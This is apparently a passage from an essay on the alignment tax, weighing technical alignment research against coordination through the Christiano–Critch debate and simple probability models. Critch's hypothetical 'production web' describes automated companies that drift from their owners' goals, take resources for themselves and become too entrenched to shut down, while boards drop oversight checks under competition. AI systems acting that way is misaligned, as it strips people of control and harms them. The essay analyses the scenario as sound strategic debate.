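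MIRI and Christiano disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. In 2019 Christiano thought there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving the problem on paper in advance, and he believed MIRI's researchers thought aligning prosaic AI was probably impossible. If MIRI's researchers are right, research can't reduce the tax in time. Developers would then have to pay Max Tax by not building the system, and only a halt would make everyone pay it. Christiano told AI Impacts that he would still have some hope in that case, because people don't want to build an AI that destroys what they value. But he thought this depended on having a clear argument that trial and error would fail, and alignment researchers are the people most likely to find one.

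### Can aligned systems compete their way to disaster?

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who used to work at MIRI, favours more work on coordination even if developers learn to align each system with its owner. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) describes a scenario he calls the "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, too quickly for regulators to follow. They sell people many cheap goods, so nobody can make a legal case that they do harm. By the time people realize that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, they are too dependent on the companies to shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

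Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries with loose rules attract business from countries with strict ones. The ending is the same each time, because competition rewards whoever gives up human control fastest. If someone corrects one company, another takes its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve individual systems.

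Christiano thought the systems in the story were badly misaligned. An aligned company could automate and invest just as much and still use its wealth as its shareholders wished. The story doesn't explain why the machines secure electricity for themselves but not oxygen for their owners.

Critch answered that the misalignment would develop gradually. At first an automated chief executive regularly checks its decisions with the board. These checks are an alignment tax because they slow the company down. The board stops paying the tax when it tells the chief executive to act without checking, even after the chief executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they don't reach an agreement, and competition law may prevent one.

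He also warned against treating a nearly aligned system as a perfectly aligned one. If each decision preserves 99.99% of what the owners want, 37% remains after 10,000 decisions and almost nothing after a million. This assumes that the errors multiply and nobody corrects them. Christiano would say that an aligned system helps its owners notice and correct its errors, and that a system that behaves well only under daily supervision isn't aligned.

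Another participant suggested that the two men were imagining different kinds of check. If a small team can do the check in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned and competition is the main reason the boards drop the check. If it takes a large share of the effort that went into training, the boards lack a good alignment method, and one that takes less effort might solve their problem.

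Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that alignment would make coordination much easier. Aligned, superintelligent advisers would tell governments that an uncontrolled race was about to kill everyone, including their leaders. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together had about two-fifths of the world economy. Shulman thought these few powers could force a slowdown and pay a large "tax" while staying ahead of smaller rivals. This would no longer hold if AI let a small country or company match them.

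Critch was less confident. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that, within the century, two or more cultures would race to the bottom on AI control until people died out, and only about a 3% chance of a single takeover of the world. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Good advice solves the problem only if leaders disagree about the facts, because it doesn't help much when each understands the danger but expects the other to cheat.

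### Does better research make deployed systems safer?

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about what companies do with technical progress. They had discussed this under Critch's November 2020 post, which covered research on robustness (a system's ability to behave reliably in unfamiliar conditions). Critch thought companies release a product once it is reliable enough, so better research mostly brings the release forward. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

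Suppose a product's reliability and speed both start at zero and each improve by 5 points a month. Critch's company releases the product when reliability reaches 50, and Christiano's releases it when the two scores add up to 100. Both wait ten months and release a product with a reliability of 50. Better research then doubles the rate at which reliability improves:

| Release rule | Month of release | Reliability at release |
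|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Reliability and speed add up to 100 | 6.7 | 67 |

Research brings the release forward under both rules, but it makes the product safer only under Christiano's. Critch's rule is a form of risk compensation, because the company uses all of the progress to release earlier. But Christiano noticed that the production web doesn't fit this rule. Its companies trade alignment for capability when they choose which systems to adopt, so reducing the alignment tax should change their choice. Critch replied that companies do have a minimum standard, but that it protects only their own interests and is too low to keep humanity safe. If so, a higher minimum would have to come from an agreement or a law.

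Critch concluded that one more researcher would do more good on cooperation than on alignment. He acknowledged that cheaper alignment would make the boards' bad choice less tempting, but he expected technology companies to pay for alignment anyway because they want their products to do what they intend. This is a strong reason to leave commercially useful work, such as making a model follow instructions, to the companies, but a weaker reason to leave them the problem of systems whose work people can't check, because a product can sell well even if that problem is unsolved.

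Christiano agreed that improving institutions is among the most valuable things people can work on. But he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it, and he thought studying how existing institutions coordinate was more useful than studying how artificial agents play games with one another. Critch thought technical ideas could help human institutions too, for example by letting rivals prove to each other that they are keeping a promise.

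Rohin Shah pointed out that the production web story requires failures of both alignment and coordination, so fixing either would make it implausible. He guessed that technical research on intent alignment was slightly more valuable at the time, but thought people should give more weight to which subject interested them. Critch welcomed this and said he had never wanted everyone to leave alignment, only to stop others from treating it as the only way to help.

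### When progress on one helps the other

A simple model shows what Shah's point implies for where to put effort. Let r be the chance that research alone prevents a catastrophe, and k the chance that coordination does. If the two are independent, the world fails only when both fail, so

chance of success = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − k).

The numbers below are illustrative.

| | r | k | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
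| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Better research | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Better coordination | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| Better research that also makes agreement easier | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.58 |

Raising r by 0.1 gains slightly more than raising k by 0.1, because research matters only in the 80% of cases where coordination fails, while coordination matters only in the 70% where research fails. If neither affects the other's chance of success, they are substitutes, because progress on one makes the other less necessary. They become complements when progress on one also advances the other. In the last row, a lower alignment tax raises k from 0.2 to 0.3, and the gain from the same research grows from 0.08 to 0.14. An agreement that gives researchers more time could raise r in the same way.

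The chances that research and coordination succeed probably aren't independent. Christiano noted that an incompetent society is more likely to fail at both alignment and coordination. In the extreme case, coordination succeeds only in worlds where research also succeeds. The overall chance of success is then 0.3 instead of 0.44, and raising k to 0.3 adds nothing.

But he also thought that strength in one area could make up for weakness in another, which the formula leaves out because it counts only complete successes. In the earlier example, four developers face a tax of 18, and inspectors catch half of all cheats. If researchers cut the tax to 12 but nobody sets a penalty, all four still skip it. If the developers agree on a penalty of 14 but the tax stays at 18, they still gain by cheating. With both the lower tax and the penalty, the agreement holds.

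Research can therefore succeed without eliminating the alignment tax. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith sets two goals: to avoid losing control of AI and to gain the main benefits of superintelligence. A method could achieve both and still be less efficient than an unaligned rival, provided an agreement or law kept the rival off the market. Researchers who expect such an agreement or law can aim lower than Christiano's target of full competitiveness.

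Adding Christiano's later danger to the model changes which response looks better. Let c be the chance that a world which gets past AI through research alone learns to coordinate before the next danger. If early coordination also protects against that danger, then

chance of success = k + (1 − k) × r × c.

When c is 1, this is the earlier formula. With P₁ at 0.2 and P₂ at 0.7, c is 0.625. The starting chance is then 0.35. Adding 0.1 to r raises it to 0.40, and adding 0.1 to k raises it to 0.43. With these starting values, research is the better choice only if c is above about 91%, far more than the one-half Christiano defended. His model therefore supports coordination more strongly than he concluded.

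That result depends on early coordination being broad and lasting. A treaty that covers only large AI training runs might do nothing about an engineered virus, and coordination would then lose most of its advantage. The comparison also assumes that raising r by 0.1 takes the same effort as raising k by 0.1, which nobody has shown. A thousand researchers might raise r by 0.1, whereas a thousand people lobbying for a treaty might not change k at all if the two largest powers refused to sign.

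### Time, cost and the response of coordination

The choice depends partly on how much time is left. If each extra year of research adds 0.05 to r, an agreement that delays dangerous AI by two years is worth as much as the better research in the table, provided researchers can use those years, as Amodei thinks they now can. Coordination also takes time, because even governments that want to stop can't do so safely until they can monitor each other. If only a year or two remains, that is a reason to start work on monitoring now, even for people who hope never to need a halt.

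The size of the tax matters too, because a small reduction helps most when the tax is just above what developers would accept on their own. When it is far above that, effort is better spent on enforcement. If no known method works at all, the immediate choice is between halting and accepting the risk, while researchers look for a method that would allow a halt to end. People who disagree about priorities may therefore agree about strategy and differ only in their estimates of the tax.

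The effect of cheaper safety on k is the hardest quantity to estimate. The rise from 0.2 to 0.3 in the table is an assumption, and incidents seem to have done more than cost to bring about the agreements of 2026. k could even fall if a partial success persuades governments that the danger has passed. In the model, it would have to fall from 0.2 to below about 0.07 to cancel the benefit of raising r to 0.4. A fall that large seems unlikely after a modest technical advance, but more plausible after one that companies advertise as a complete solution.
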